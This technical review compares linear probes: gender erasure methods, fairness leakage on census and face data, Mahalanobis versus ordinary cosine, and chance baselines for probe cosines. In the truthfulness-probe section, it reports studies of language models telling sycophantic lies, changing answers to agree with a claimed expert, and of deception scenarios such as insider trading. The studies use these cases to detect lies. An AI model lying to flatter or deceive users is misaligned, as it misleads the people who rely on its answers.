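Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to embeddings of English words, using the 7,500 words closest to "he" and the 7,500 closest to "she". A linear classifier separated the two sets perfectly at first. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. They also compared ten learned directions with ten chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man". Removing the learned directions lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the hand-picked ones lowered it only to 80.7%. They concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions carry gender.

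Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that removing a single direction from the embeddings is enough to remove the linear signal. That direction is the mean difference δ, the average embedding of one group minus that of the other. By their count, the iterative method needs 10 to 15 rounds to do the same.

When they repeated the word experiments, a linear classifier scored 34.1% after mean projection and 34.9% after the iterative method. Both scores are close to chance for three groups of words (masculine, feminine and neutral). Mean projection needs two directions for three groups. A neural network scored 81.6% and 85.0% respectively. The iterative method had also made the embeddings agree better with human judgements of word similarity, but adding random projections to the single one improved agreement equally,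 so some effects of the later rounds had nothing to do with gender.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated numbers and men average 1 higher than women on each. Within each gender, the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 2. The best linear probe gives less weight to the noisier number, so its weights are (1, 0.25), and its AUROC is 0.79. Removing that direction leaves only (−0.25, 1), along which men still average higher than women, so a second probe reaches an AUROC of 0.60. If the researcher removes δ = (1, 1) instead, only (1, −1) remains. Men and women have the same average along it, so a linear probe can't predict gender from it.

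The cosine between the two gender probes is 0, because 1 × (−0.25) + 0.25 × 1 = 0. If a proxy probe pointed along (−0.25, 1), its cosine with the gender probe along (1, 0.25) would also be 0, even though its score would predict gender with an AUROC of 0.60.

*LEACE* (2023) proves the general result that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, on any convex measure of error, if and only if all groups have the same average embedding. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for that group's average embedding. With a convex error measure, replacing each person's score with their group's average can't increase the expected error. If the groups have the same average embedding, this replacement gives everyone the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well.

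For a two-group attribute, removing δ is therefore always enough. But any direction that isn't at right angles to δ separates the group averages to some extent. In an embedding of 300 numbers, an iterative search can find many such directions, and the number it removes depends more on how the search works than on how many directions are needed to represent gender.

### When an overall probe finds nothing

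Men and women can have equal averages overall but different averages among people with similar incomes. He et al. prove that if the task label and the attribute are associated, an embedding that hides the attribute from linear probes both overall and within each task label can't keep a linear signal for the task.

The reason is easiest to see when the gender gap is the same at both income levels. Let c be the average difference between men and women with the same income label, and t the average difference between high and low earners of the same gender. Men are more often high earners, so the overall difference between men and women is

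c + βt

Erasing gender overall makes this sum zero, so c = −βt. On Adult, β is 0.198, so any remaining income signal must come with a gender gap among people with the same income label that is about a fifth as large and opposite in sign.

He and colleagues observed the same thing in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. After erasure with the LEACE method, an attack on the embeddings across all patients did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the embeddings still revealed who had a tube. They also warn that a score of 0.5 on the data used for the erasure is not evidence of success, because a linear probe will always score exactly that there, however it does on new data.

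Nonlinear probes can find more information than linear ones. FairSplit learns to divide the numbers in an embedding between a "Fair Space" and a "Sensitive Space", and the task head uses only the Fair Space. FairSplit's training penalises statistical dependence between the Fair Space and the protected attribute. Shkabrii and colleagues froze the trained models and tried to recover the attribute from the Fair Space with a logistic regression and with a neural network that had two hidden layers. In four of their tests, they trained FairSplit on a small network on top of frozen features from CLIP, a large image model.

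| Data and task | Attribute | Guessing | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CLIP), smiling | Gender | 50% | 50–64% | 95.9% |
| Faces (CLIP), young | Gender | 50% | 50–64% | 89.0% |
| Faces (CLIP), high cheekbones | Gender | 50% | 50–64% | 97.2% |
| Faces (CLIP), wavy hair | Gender | 50% | 64.4% | 94.8% |
| Faces (ResNet-18), attractive | Gender | 50% | 88.2% | 94.5% |
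| Adult, income | Gender | 50% | 60.5% | 78.5% |
| UTKFace, age group | Race | 33% | 48.9% | 60.6% |
| COMPAS, reoffending | Gender and age | 25% | 25.3% | 35.2% |

The figures are balanced accuracies on held-out data. On the CLIP features, the linear probe recovered little or a moderate amount of the gender information, while the neural network recovered nearly all of it. On Adult, FairSplit reduced the linear probe's accuracy by 11 points compared with an ordinary model, but it reduced the neural network's accuracy by less than one point. The attribute had leaked in every case by Elazar and Goldberg's definition.

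### The reply for linear heads

Shkabrii and colleagues reply that the classifier that will use the embedding is what matters. Many networks end in a linear head, which can't use information that only a nonlinear probe can find. The theoretical guarantee that Shkabrii and colleagues give covers only linear heads. On the Adult dataset, the parity gap fell from 19.4 points to 1.0, even though a neural network could still recover gender about as well as before.

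They also tested a head that played no part in training the Fair Space. They froze the Fair Space of the CLIP model trained to detect high cheekbones, then trained a new linear head to predict whether a person is young, without using gender labels. The parity gap was 9.1 points, compared with 21.4 for an ordinary model. The method helped somewhat less with nonlinear heads. On the faces rated for attractiveness, it reduced the gap from 53.7 to 23.1 points, whereas with a linear head the gap fell to 18.3.

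The reply is right about a linear head's average score but not about its decisions, which depend on a threshold. Suppose an embedding is a single number, which is 0 for every woman, −1 for half the men and +1 for the other half. Men and women have the same average, so a logistic regression can't use the number to predict gender. But a linear head that approves everyone above 0.5 approves half the men and none of the women.

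*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) addresses this by requiring that linear classifiers fail to predict the attribute even after their scores are converted to yes-or-no answers. If they fail, a linear head with two possible outcomes can reveal only a limited amount about a two-group attribute through its decisions. The guarantee doesn't extend to heads that choose among three or more classes, because picking the highest score is not a linear operation. In the same example, a head with scores −z, 0.5 and z picks the second class for every woman and one of the other two for every man, so its predictions reveal gender completely.

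The reply also depends on the developer controlling what happens to the embedding. He and colleagues consider hospitals that share embeddings of medical images instead of the images. A recipient can train any kind of classifier on the embeddings, so a hospital that wants to keep an attribute private has to test nonlinear probes as well.

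## The case for weighting the comparison by the spread of the data

A probe's weight on one of the numbers in an embedding matters only to the extent that the number differs between people. If everyone's tenth number lies between 0.49 and 0.51, adding 1 to its weight changes the gap between any two people's scores by at most 0.02. Ordinary cosine similarity treats that weight the same as any other. Some researchers therefore adjust cosine similarity so that directions in which the embeddings barely vary count for little.

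Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Two probes with weight vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) rank people in almost the same order, because the first coordinate typically moves a person's score by about 10 and the second by about 0.3. Yet their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes them look like near opposites.

The Mahalanobis cosine takes this into account:

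cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, with the variance of each number in the embedding on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. When the numbers are uncorrelated, uᵀΣv multiplies the two probes' weights on each number by that number's variance and sums the results. In the example, this gives 100 × 1 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 × (−3) = 99.91, while uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv are both 100.09. The weighted cosine is therefore 99.91/100.09 = 0.998.

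Weighting can also lower the cosine. Suppose men and women differ only on the second number, so that the gender probe is (0, 1). Its ordinary cosine with (1, 3) is 0.95, but its weighted cosine is only 0.03, because the score from (1, 3) depends almost entirely on the first number. The (1, 3) probe would predict gender with an AUROC below 0.52. The second number still affects the weighted cosine despite its very small variance, because the gender probe uses only that number.

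### A correlation between two scores

With the full covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. Let m be the average embedding. A person's score differs from the average by u·(z − m) under u and by v·(z − m) under v. The average product of these differences is the covariance of the scores, uᵀΣv, and the variances are uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv. Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives the formula above.

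A researcher can compute the Mahalanobis cosine without looking at the weight vectors, by running both probes on the same people and correlating the scores. The result depends on who those people are, so the scores may correlate strongly for respondents to a national survey and less strongly for one bank's applicants.

If two weight vectors aren't parallel, their weighted cosine can take any value between −1 and 1, depending on the covariance matrix. So the ordinary cosines of 0.25 and 0.02 that Chaudhari and colleagues reported don't show whether the proxy probe's scores were closer to the gender probe's or to the income probe's.

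The earlier example of two probes at right angles shows the benefit. The gender probe is (1, 0.25) and the proxy probe is (−0.25, 1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, although the proxy probe's score predicts gender with an AUROC of 0.60, while their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.37.

The name comes from Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two data points are using the inverse of Σ. Probes need Σ itself, because a weight vector is a list of coefficients, not a point. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that rewriting the embeddings in new coordinates changes the points by one rule and the probe weights by the inverse rule, so that every score stays the same. A cosine between probes is therefore meaningful only with a stated inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors. The same applies to a cosine between a probe and a mean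 difference, which Yao and colleagues treat as different kinds of object.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

Much of the evidence for weighting comes from a dispute about whether language models have one internal direction for truth or many. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to judge from a language model's internal state whether it had answered a question correctly, one for each of seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Most pairs of the probes' weight vectors had an ordinary cosine below 0.5, and most probes did considerably worse on another set's questions than the probe fitted to that set. They concluded that each task has its own geometry of truth.

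Cosine similarity was only a moderate guide to which probes would transfer. Its correlation with the change in AUROC was 0.59 (R² = 0.35), so a straight-line fit left about two thirds of the variation in that change unexplained.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that the problem lies in the ordinary cosine. They took embeddings of 8,192 numbers from a middle layer of the language model Llama-3.3-70B and fitted a logistic regression to each of several datasets:

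- Five contained true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics.
- One contained sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.
- One told the model to pose as a dishonest person, so that true statements counted as lies.
- Three came from earlier tests of deception, such as insider trading.

They then tested each probe on the other datasets. For each test dataset, they compared the probe's AUROC with its cosine similarity to the probe fitted on that dataset, weighted by the covariance of the test data.

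The Mahalanobis cosine predicted the AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Most of the ordinary cosines were close to zero, so they did little to distinguish good transfer, such as the definitions probe on facts (AUROC 0.99), from poor transfer, such as the sycophantic-lies probe on definitions (0.60).

The researchers' explanation is that the embeddings vary along far fewer directions than they have dimensions. They put the effective dimension below 100 in the main text and below 200 in an appendix. The thousands of remaining directions barely affect the scores, but the probes' weights on them add noise to the ordinary cosine. In simulations with 500 to 1,000 dimensions and five kinds of distribution, the Mahalanobis cosine had an R² of at least 0.957, while the ordinary cosine's R² never exceeded 0.553. The Adult embeddings discussed earlier have only 50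 or 64 dimensions, so fewer directions can add noise, and weighting may improve the comparison less.

The study also compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes for definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version, where the probes' directions were also further apart. Because the study reports both AUROC and angle, its change in angle is easier to interpret than the one Pandey and colleagues reported without the gender classifier's accuracy.

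### Dissimilar probes can share a direction

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a shared direction may exist even when probes are dissimilar. In their experiments, a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including those where transfer had failed. A probe fitted to one dataset mixes general and specialised signals, and the specialised ones can dominate its weight vector.

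Suppose an embedding has three numbers that, within each class, are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. True statements average 1 higher than false ones on the first number in both datasets A and B. They also average 3 higher on the second number only in A, and 3 higher on the third only in B. The best probe for A is (1, 3, 0) and the best probe for B is (1, 0, 3). Their ordinary cosine is 0.1, and their weighted cosine on B is 0.18. The probe for A reaches an AUROC of only 0.59 on B, while the first number alone reaches 0.76 on both datasets.

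Likewise, a low weighted cosine between the proxy and gender probes means that their scores differ, but another direction may still predict both labels fairly well.

However, a direction that works across tasks may be a sum of specialised ones. Azizian and colleagues added up the weight vectors of their seven probes. The resulting probe performed about as well as one trained on all seven sets, and slightly worse than the specialised probes. They took this as further evidence that the directions are separate. The result could also support the existence of a shared direction, since the sum is itself a single direction that works across tasks.

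*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests whether a language model uses such directions by shifting the internal state of a smaller Llama model along various truth directions and measuring its preference for correct answers over wrong ones. Most of the specialised directions slightly strengthened this preference, but the general direction weakened it. The test used only factual questions, which favours the specialised directions fitted to facts.

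### Gender probes and general language tasks

Three of the same researchers, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), then extended the comparison to gender in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. They used three language models and 24 datasets. Ten datasets concerned truthfulness, six concerned gender, and eight were standard language tasks such as classifying reviews by sentiment. The gender datasets included tweets, short biographies and people's descriptions of happy moments.

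For each pair of datasets, half of the target data was used to fit the target's own probe and estimate the covariance. The other half was used to measure the AUROC of the probe from the other dataset, which shows how well that probe ranked the target examples. The table shows how well each cosine similarity predicted this AUROC.

| Language model and datasets | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
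|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The ordinary cosine had its best results on gender, so it has some use for comparing gender probes. But it was almost useless on the general tasks, and a researcher couldn't tell from the cosine alone which case applies. It also varied more between the two studies. On truthfulness with the larger Llama model, its R² was 0.56 in the first study and 0.441 in the second, while the weighted cosine's was 0.98 in both.

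Rescaling each number in the embedding by its own variance and ignoring the covariances between numbers is simpler, but it lost most of the benefit of using the full covariance matrix. The R² fell to 0.675 on gender, slightly below the ordinary cosine, and to 0.002 on the general tasks. Standardising the columns of an embedding is therefore not a substitute for using the full matrix.

The practical benefit is smaller than it appears from these figures because fitting the target probe requires labels, as it does for the ordinary cosine, and anyone who has labels can measure the AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and suggest that a target probe fitted without labels might remove it.

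A related line of work already avoids labels. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) studies how often independently trained classifiers agree on familiar and on new data. In many cases, agreement on the two kinds of data follows the same straight line as accuracy, so researchers can estimate accuracy on new data from agreement alone. According to Ying and colleagues, the similarity between classifiers in that theory is algebraically equal to the Mahalanobis cosine.

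### Why the weighted cosine predicts AUROC

Ying and colleagues also prove why the relation is so close. Their theorem is about a probe's weight vector w and how well its score separates two equally large groups, here men and women. Let δ be the mean difference and Σ_W the within-group covariance, averaged over the two groups. The probe's signal-to-noise ratio is the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of scores within a group:

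s = w·δ / √(wᵀΣ_W w)

The proof has four steps.

**Split the covariance.** Each group's average embedding lies δ/2 from the overall average, in opposite directions. This adds (δ/2)(δ/2)ᵀ to the covariance within groups, so

Σ = Σ_W + δδᵀ/4

**Express AUROC in terms of s.** If scores follow a bell curve within each group, the difference between a random man's score and a random woman's score does too. Its mean is w·δ and its variance is 2wᵀΣ_W w. The chance that it is positive is

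AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

The Fisher direction, w_F = Σ_W⁻¹δ, has the highest signal-to-noise ratio of any linear probe. This maximum is the Fisher distance z, where z² = δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ. These definitions imply that Σ_W w_F = δ and w_F·δ = z².

**Substitute into the weighted cosine.** Write v for wᵀΣ_W w, so that w·δ = s√v. The three parts of the formula become

wᵀΣw_F = s√v (1 + z²/4)

wᵀΣw = v (1 + s²/4)

w_FᵀΣw_F = z² (1 + z²/4)

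Dividing the first by the square roots of the other two gives

cos_Σ(w, w_F) = (s/z) × √[(1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)]

The weighted cosine measures how strongly a probe's score correlates with gender, as a fraction of the correlation the best linear probe achieves. With gender coded as 0 or 1, the correlation is s/√(4 + s²) for a given probe and z/√(4 + z²) for the best probe, and the weighted cosine is the first divided by the second. In the earlier two-number example, the correlation is 0.18 for the proxy probe and 0.49 for the best probe, so the weighted cosine is 0.18/0.49, or 0.37.

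The weighted cosine is a fraction, so it doesn't measure how good the best probe is. In the earlier embedding of 50 numbers, the proxy and gender probes pointed the same way but barely beat guessing. Their weighted and ordinary cosines are both 1, although each probe's score correlates with gender at only 0.05.

### Why the relation is nearly straight

When the best probe separates the groups almost perfectly, its score is nearly a copy of the label, and the weighted cosine approaches s/√(4 + s²). The table compares this limit with the AUROC. The last column gives values from the straight line 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine, which has the same slope as the curve at the centre.

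| Signal-to-noise ratio s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Both the cosine and the AUROC rise quickly and then level off as they approach 1. Because they level off in similar ways, a plot of one against the other is nearly straight until the probe is close to perfect. The slope is 1/√π, or 0.564, at the centre, rises to 0.63 when s is about 1.4, and then falls towards zero.

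The slope also depends on z, but barely changes once z exceeds 20. Ying and colleagues report that z was above 20 in every one of their datasets, which is why a single line fits them all. But they calculated z on the same examples they used to fit the probes, in embeddings with more dimensions than examples, which probably exaggerates the separation. A true Fisher distance of 20 would mean essentially perfect ranking of new examples. They report only that the probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.95 on their own tasks, which requires a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2.3.

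### Where the relation fails, and what to expect on Adult

Ying and colleagues tested four ways to break the straight-line relation. They ran the first two on their language-model data, where the usual R² was 0.98, and the other two in simulations.

| Departure from the theorem | R² of a single straight line |
|---|---|
| Weighting by within-group covariance instead of total covariance | 0.83 |
| Using the mean difference as the target probe | 0.79 |
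| Mixing datasets with different degrees of class imbalance | 0.84 |
| Mixing datasets with different degrees of weak separation | 0.666 |

Weak separation would matter most on the Adult data. Shkabrii and colleagues' linear probe recovered gender from an ordinary income-prediction model with a balanced accuracy of 71.7%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the cut-off lies halfway between the groups, balanced accuracy is Φ(s/2), where s is the distance between the group means in standard deviations. That makes s about 1.15 for the ordinary model and about 0.53 for their FairSplit model, where the probe scored 60.5%. Both values fall within the range of z, 0.1 to 2, that Ying and colleagues simulated for this failure.

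Within any one embedding, the relation between weighted cosine and AUROC is still close to a straight line, but the slope differs between embeddings. If a proxy probe had a weighted cosine of 0.5 with the gender probe, its score would predict gender with an AUROC of about 0.79 in an embedding where men and women were almost perfectly separable, about 0.64 in the ordinary income model's embedding, and about 0.57 in FairSplit's. Comparing weighted cosines across debiasing methods would therefore be misleading without the gender probe's accuracy for each method.

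Class imbalance is a minor problem here. When a share π of people belong to one group, π(1 − π) replaces the 1/4 in the formulas. With 67.5% men, this is 0.219 instead of 0.25, which makes the line at most 7% steeper. For the income label, where 24.8% of people are in the high-income class, the increase is at most 16%. The simulations covered much greater imbalance, down to 0.4% in one class.

With the within-group covariance, the weighted cosine becomes s/z, the proxy probe's signal-to-noise ratio divided by the best probe's. Unlike the AUROC, s/z doesn't level off, which matters when the groups are far apart. At Adult's level of separation, using the within-group covariance by mistake would do little harm. A proxy probe with half the best probe's signal-to-noise ratio would get 0.50 with the within-group covariance and 0.55 with the total covariance.

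Mean-difference probes would cause problems if a fairness researcher used δ itself as the gender direction, as mean projection does when it erases gender. One theoretical result supports comparing mean differences with the ordinary cosine. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) considers a probe that points along the mean difference between red squares and red circles. When someone applies it to blue squares and circles, their average scores differ in proportion to the cosine between the red and blue mean differences. But AUROC also depends on the spread of scores around those averages, and the ordinary cosine accounts for that spread only if the embeddings vary equally in every direction.

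Fairness studies mostly use logistic regression, which gives the Fisher direction when both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance. Ying and colleagues found the two directions nearly interchangeable on their data, but they expect a larger mismatch when the groups are harder to separate, as in the Adult census data. They tested only language models, so it is still unknown how closely the directions match in a small network trained on census records.

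### The causal inner product

As an alternative to weighting by the covariance of the data, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) derives a weighting from the meanings of words. A language model has one vector for the text so far and one for each possible next word, and the dot product of the two determines how likely that word is. Stretching all the word vectors in some direction and shrinking the text vectors by the same factor in that direction leaves every prediction unchanged, so training doesn't determine the angles between word vectors.

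Park and colleagues fix the angles with a principle. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are an example, because English and French both have words for "king" and "queen". The vectors for such concepts, they propose, should be at right angles. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept gives no information about the other. This leads to a family of inner products, from which they pick the simplest:

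⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Here γ stands for the word vectors, and Cov(γ) is their covariance over the whole vocabulary. The theory leaves one free parameter for each dimension, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing the values of these parameters.

They tested this on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, estimating each from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, except related ones, such as different verb forms. Shifting the model's internal state in the corresponding gender direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making the capitalized "King" more likely.

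This weighting differs from the Mahalanobis cosine in more than the inverse. It uses one matrix for the whole language model, calculated from its vocabulary, whereas the matrix in the Mahalanobis cosine depends on the embeddings of the people or texts under study. The vectors being compared also differ. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe fitted to detect French could learn to use signs of gender, but a direction calculated from pairs of words with the same meaning would not pick up that correlation.

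Researchers disagree about how much the orthogonality shows. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the patterns in this line of work appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. One reason is that random vectors in many dimensions tend to be nearly orthogonal. The ordinary cosine may also do better than the theory implies. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that unrelated concepts tend to be nearly orthogonal even without weighting, and offers a reason training might produce this.

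*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested more directly whether the covariance of the word vectors picks out meaningful directions. It used the covariance to transfer concepts from one language to another in 17 language models and four language pairs, then repeated this with fake covariance matrices that had the same variances but random directions. The real matrices beat an unweighted method in 50.3% of cases and the fake ones in 51.0%, so the real directions gave no advantage. This counts against one use of the causal inner product, though the test did not examine whether separable concepts are orthogonal.

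Acharya and colleagues also found that concepts tend to lie in directions where the word vectors vary little. In 13 of the 17 models, this tendency was stronger for concepts than for random directions. An analysis that keeps only the directions with the most variance could therefore miss these concepts. The Mahalanobis cosine doesn't discard low-variance directions, since a probe that relies on one gives that direction a large weight.

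Yao and colleagues see value in the causal inner product even if its results are open to dispute, because researchers who use it must say which inner product their claim depends on. For the fairness question, though, its founding principle is a drawback. A person's gender and income can vary separately, so the principle would require their directions to be orthogonal. If the inner product were chosen to meet that requirement, a cosine of zero would not be evidence that a network had learned to keep gender and income apart.

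## How far the cosine depends on chance and on choices of fitting

Chaudhari and colleagues treated a cosine of 0.25 as high and one of 0.02 as low, but they gave no benchmark. It would help to compare these values with the cosines that unrelated directions produce by chance, and with those that the same labels produce when the probes are fitted in a different but equally reasonable way.

### What unrelated directions give

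The cosine between two random directions in an embedding of d numbers averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. If both directions have length 1 and we turn the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The standard deviation is the square root of this average.

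Real embeddings can follow this rule closely. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) measured the cosines of 10,000 random pairs of 300-dimensional word embeddings, after transforming the embeddings to even out the variance. One divided by the variance of the cosines was 309.7, close to the 300 the rule predicts.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) sets out the exact distribution, in which the density at a cosine of c is proportional to (1 − c²)^((d−3)/2). It gives these chances of a cosine at least as far from zero as 0.25:

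| Numbers in the embedding | Standard deviation of the cosine | Chance of 0.25 or more, or −0.25 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 64 | 0.13 | 4% |
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.4% |

Negative values count because the numbering of the clusters, and so the sign of the proxy probe's cosine, is arbitrary.

Whether 0.25 is large therefore depends on the number of dimensions, which Chaudhari and colleagues don't report. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* treats a cosine as significant only if it is more than three standard deviations from zero. A cosine of 0.25 passes that test only in an embedding with more than 144 dimensions. Du and colleagues used 50 dimensions, so their cosine of 0.272 for the ordinary network is 1.9 standard deviations from zero.

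The contrast between 0.25 and 0.02 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the gender and income directions were both unrelated to the proxy direction, the difference between the two cosines would have a standard deviation of √(2/d), which is 0.20 for an embedding of 50 numbers and 0.125 for one of 128. The published difference is 0.23. There were also six sets of proxy labels to choose from. With six independent cosines in an embedding of 64 numbers, the one furthest from zero would be at least 0.25 in absolute value by chance about a quarter of the time.

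A cosine of 0.02 is small for every embedding in the table, but not for all embeddings. In the 8,192 dimensions that *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* studied, it would be further from zero than the cosines of 93% of random pairs of vectors.

### Uneven variance and shuffled labels

The 1/√d rule assumes that a random weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Fitted probes don't behave like this, even when the labels are meaningless. If the weights on different numbers vary independently around zero with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

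√(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

This equals 1/√d when all the variances are the same and is larger otherwise.

How much the cosine varies by chance depends on both the embedding and the fitting method. Suppose an embedding has 128 uncorrelated numbers, ten with a variance of 10 and the rest with a variance of 0.1. If a researcher assigns gender at random, the mean difference δ will be largest on the ten numbers that vary most. The cosine between two such mean differences has a standard deviation of 0.28, as if the embedding had about 12 dimensions. A linear probe fitted without a penalty divides by the variance, so most of its random weight falls on the other 118 numbers, and the standard deviation is 0.09. If 118 numbers had the high variance and ten the low, the standard deviation would be 0.09 for the mean differences and 0.28 for the probes.

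*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) raises a similar problem with a test that measures bias by the cosines between word embeddings. It argues that uneven variance can make a real bias look larger or smaller than it is, depending on which words the test uses.

Shuffling the labels gives a baseline that takes all this into account:

1. Fit the proxy probe and the gender probe, and record their cosine.
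2. Shuffle the gender labels among the people in the data.
3. Refit the gender probe on the shuffled labels with the same settings, and record its cosine with the proxy probe.
4. Repeat the last two steps about 1,000 times, and count how often the shuffled cosine is at least as far from zero as the real one.

Brain researchers use permutation tests like this to decide which of a classifier's weights are large enough to interpret, according to *A Sparse Representation-Based Algorithm for Pattern Localization in Brain Imaging Data Analysis*. None of the fairness studies that compare probes by cosine reports such a test for its cosines.

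A full shuffle also destroys the link between gender and income, so the real cosine could exceed the baseline merely because gender is correlated with income. Shuffling gender only among people with the same income label, as in the control suggested earlier for AUROC, preserves that link. With enough data, the refitted probe should then point roughly the same way as the income probe. For the proxy that Chaudhari and colleagues used, this baseline would probably average close to 0.02, the cosine they found between the proxy and income probes. The shuffles would also show how widely the cosine varies around that average.

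Refitting the probes on different samples of people addresses a separate problem, which is that noise in the weights pulls the cosine towards zero. Let r_A be the cosine between two gender probes fitted to separate samples, and r_P the same for the proxy. If the errors in the weights are independent, then

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A × r_P)

If r_A and r_P were both 0.25, two identical directions would produce an observed cosine of 0.25. Noise this severe is unlikely with tens of thousands of census records and 50 dimensions, but it is a much greater risk for language models, whose embeddings often have more dimensions than there are labelled examples.

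### Changing the scale of one feature

Take a gender probe with weights (1, 1) and an income probe with weights (1, −1). Their cosine is 0. Now divide the first number in everyone's embedding by 10, and multiply both probes' weights on it by 10. Every score stays the same, so every prediction does too. But the weights are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of

(100 − 1)/101 = 0.98

Multiplying the first number by 10 instead gives weights of (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), and a cosine of −0.98.

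This change need not affect a network's output. Du and colleagues used ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 divides its output by 10, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this out. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions for everyone even if their probes have very different cosines.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, draws on a theory suggesting that a similarity measure shouldn't change when the model's output distribution doesn't. The ordinary cosine can change in that case, but weighting it by the covariance prevents this, because the covariance matrix changes in a way that cancels the change in the weights.

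### Standardising and regularising

Researchers often standardise an embedding before fitting a probe by subtracting each number's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the dependence on scale, because a number and one tenth of that number are identical once standardised.

The cosine between two probes depends on how the network mixes information, even when its features are standardised. Suppose one network stores two uncorrelated, standardised numbers, a and b. Another stores a and c, where c = 0.8a + 0.6b, which also has a standard deviation of 1. A probe that recovers a has weights (1, 0) in both networks. A probe that recovers b has weights (0, 1) in the first network and (−1.33, 1.67) in the second. Each probe produces the same scores in both networks, but the cosine between the two probes is 0 in the first and −0.62 in the second.

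Most researchers also regularise the probe, which means adding a penalty for large weights. The usual L2 penalty is λ|w|², where λ sets its strength. For a probe that minimises average squared error plus this penalty, the weights are proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where Σ and δ are the covariance and mean difference as before, and I is the identity matrix. Without a penalty, this is the Fisher direction. As λ grows, Σ matters less and the probe turns towards δ.

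Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 1 and 4. The class means differ by (1, 1) for gender and by (1, −2) for the proxy. Without a penalty, the probes point along (1, 0.25) and (1, −0.5), and their cosine is 0.76. The cosine falls to 0.12 with a penalty of λ = 4 and to −0.32 with a very strong penalty. Depending on the penalty, a researcher could conclude either that the proxy captures gender or that it is unrelated to gender.

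The effect of the L2 penalty also depends on the scale of the embedding's numbers. If one number is divided by 10, its weight must be ten times larger to have the same effect, and the penalty on that weight becomes a hundred times larger. A refitted probe will therefore use that number less. Yao and colleagues point out that, with an L2 penalty, a refitted probe remains equivalent only if the change of coordinates preserves all distances, as a rotation does.

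A paper that compares probes therefore needs to report both choices. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) report in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that they standardised the model's internal activations and used an L2 penalty with λ = 10. Du and colleagues don't mention either choice for their linear classifiers.

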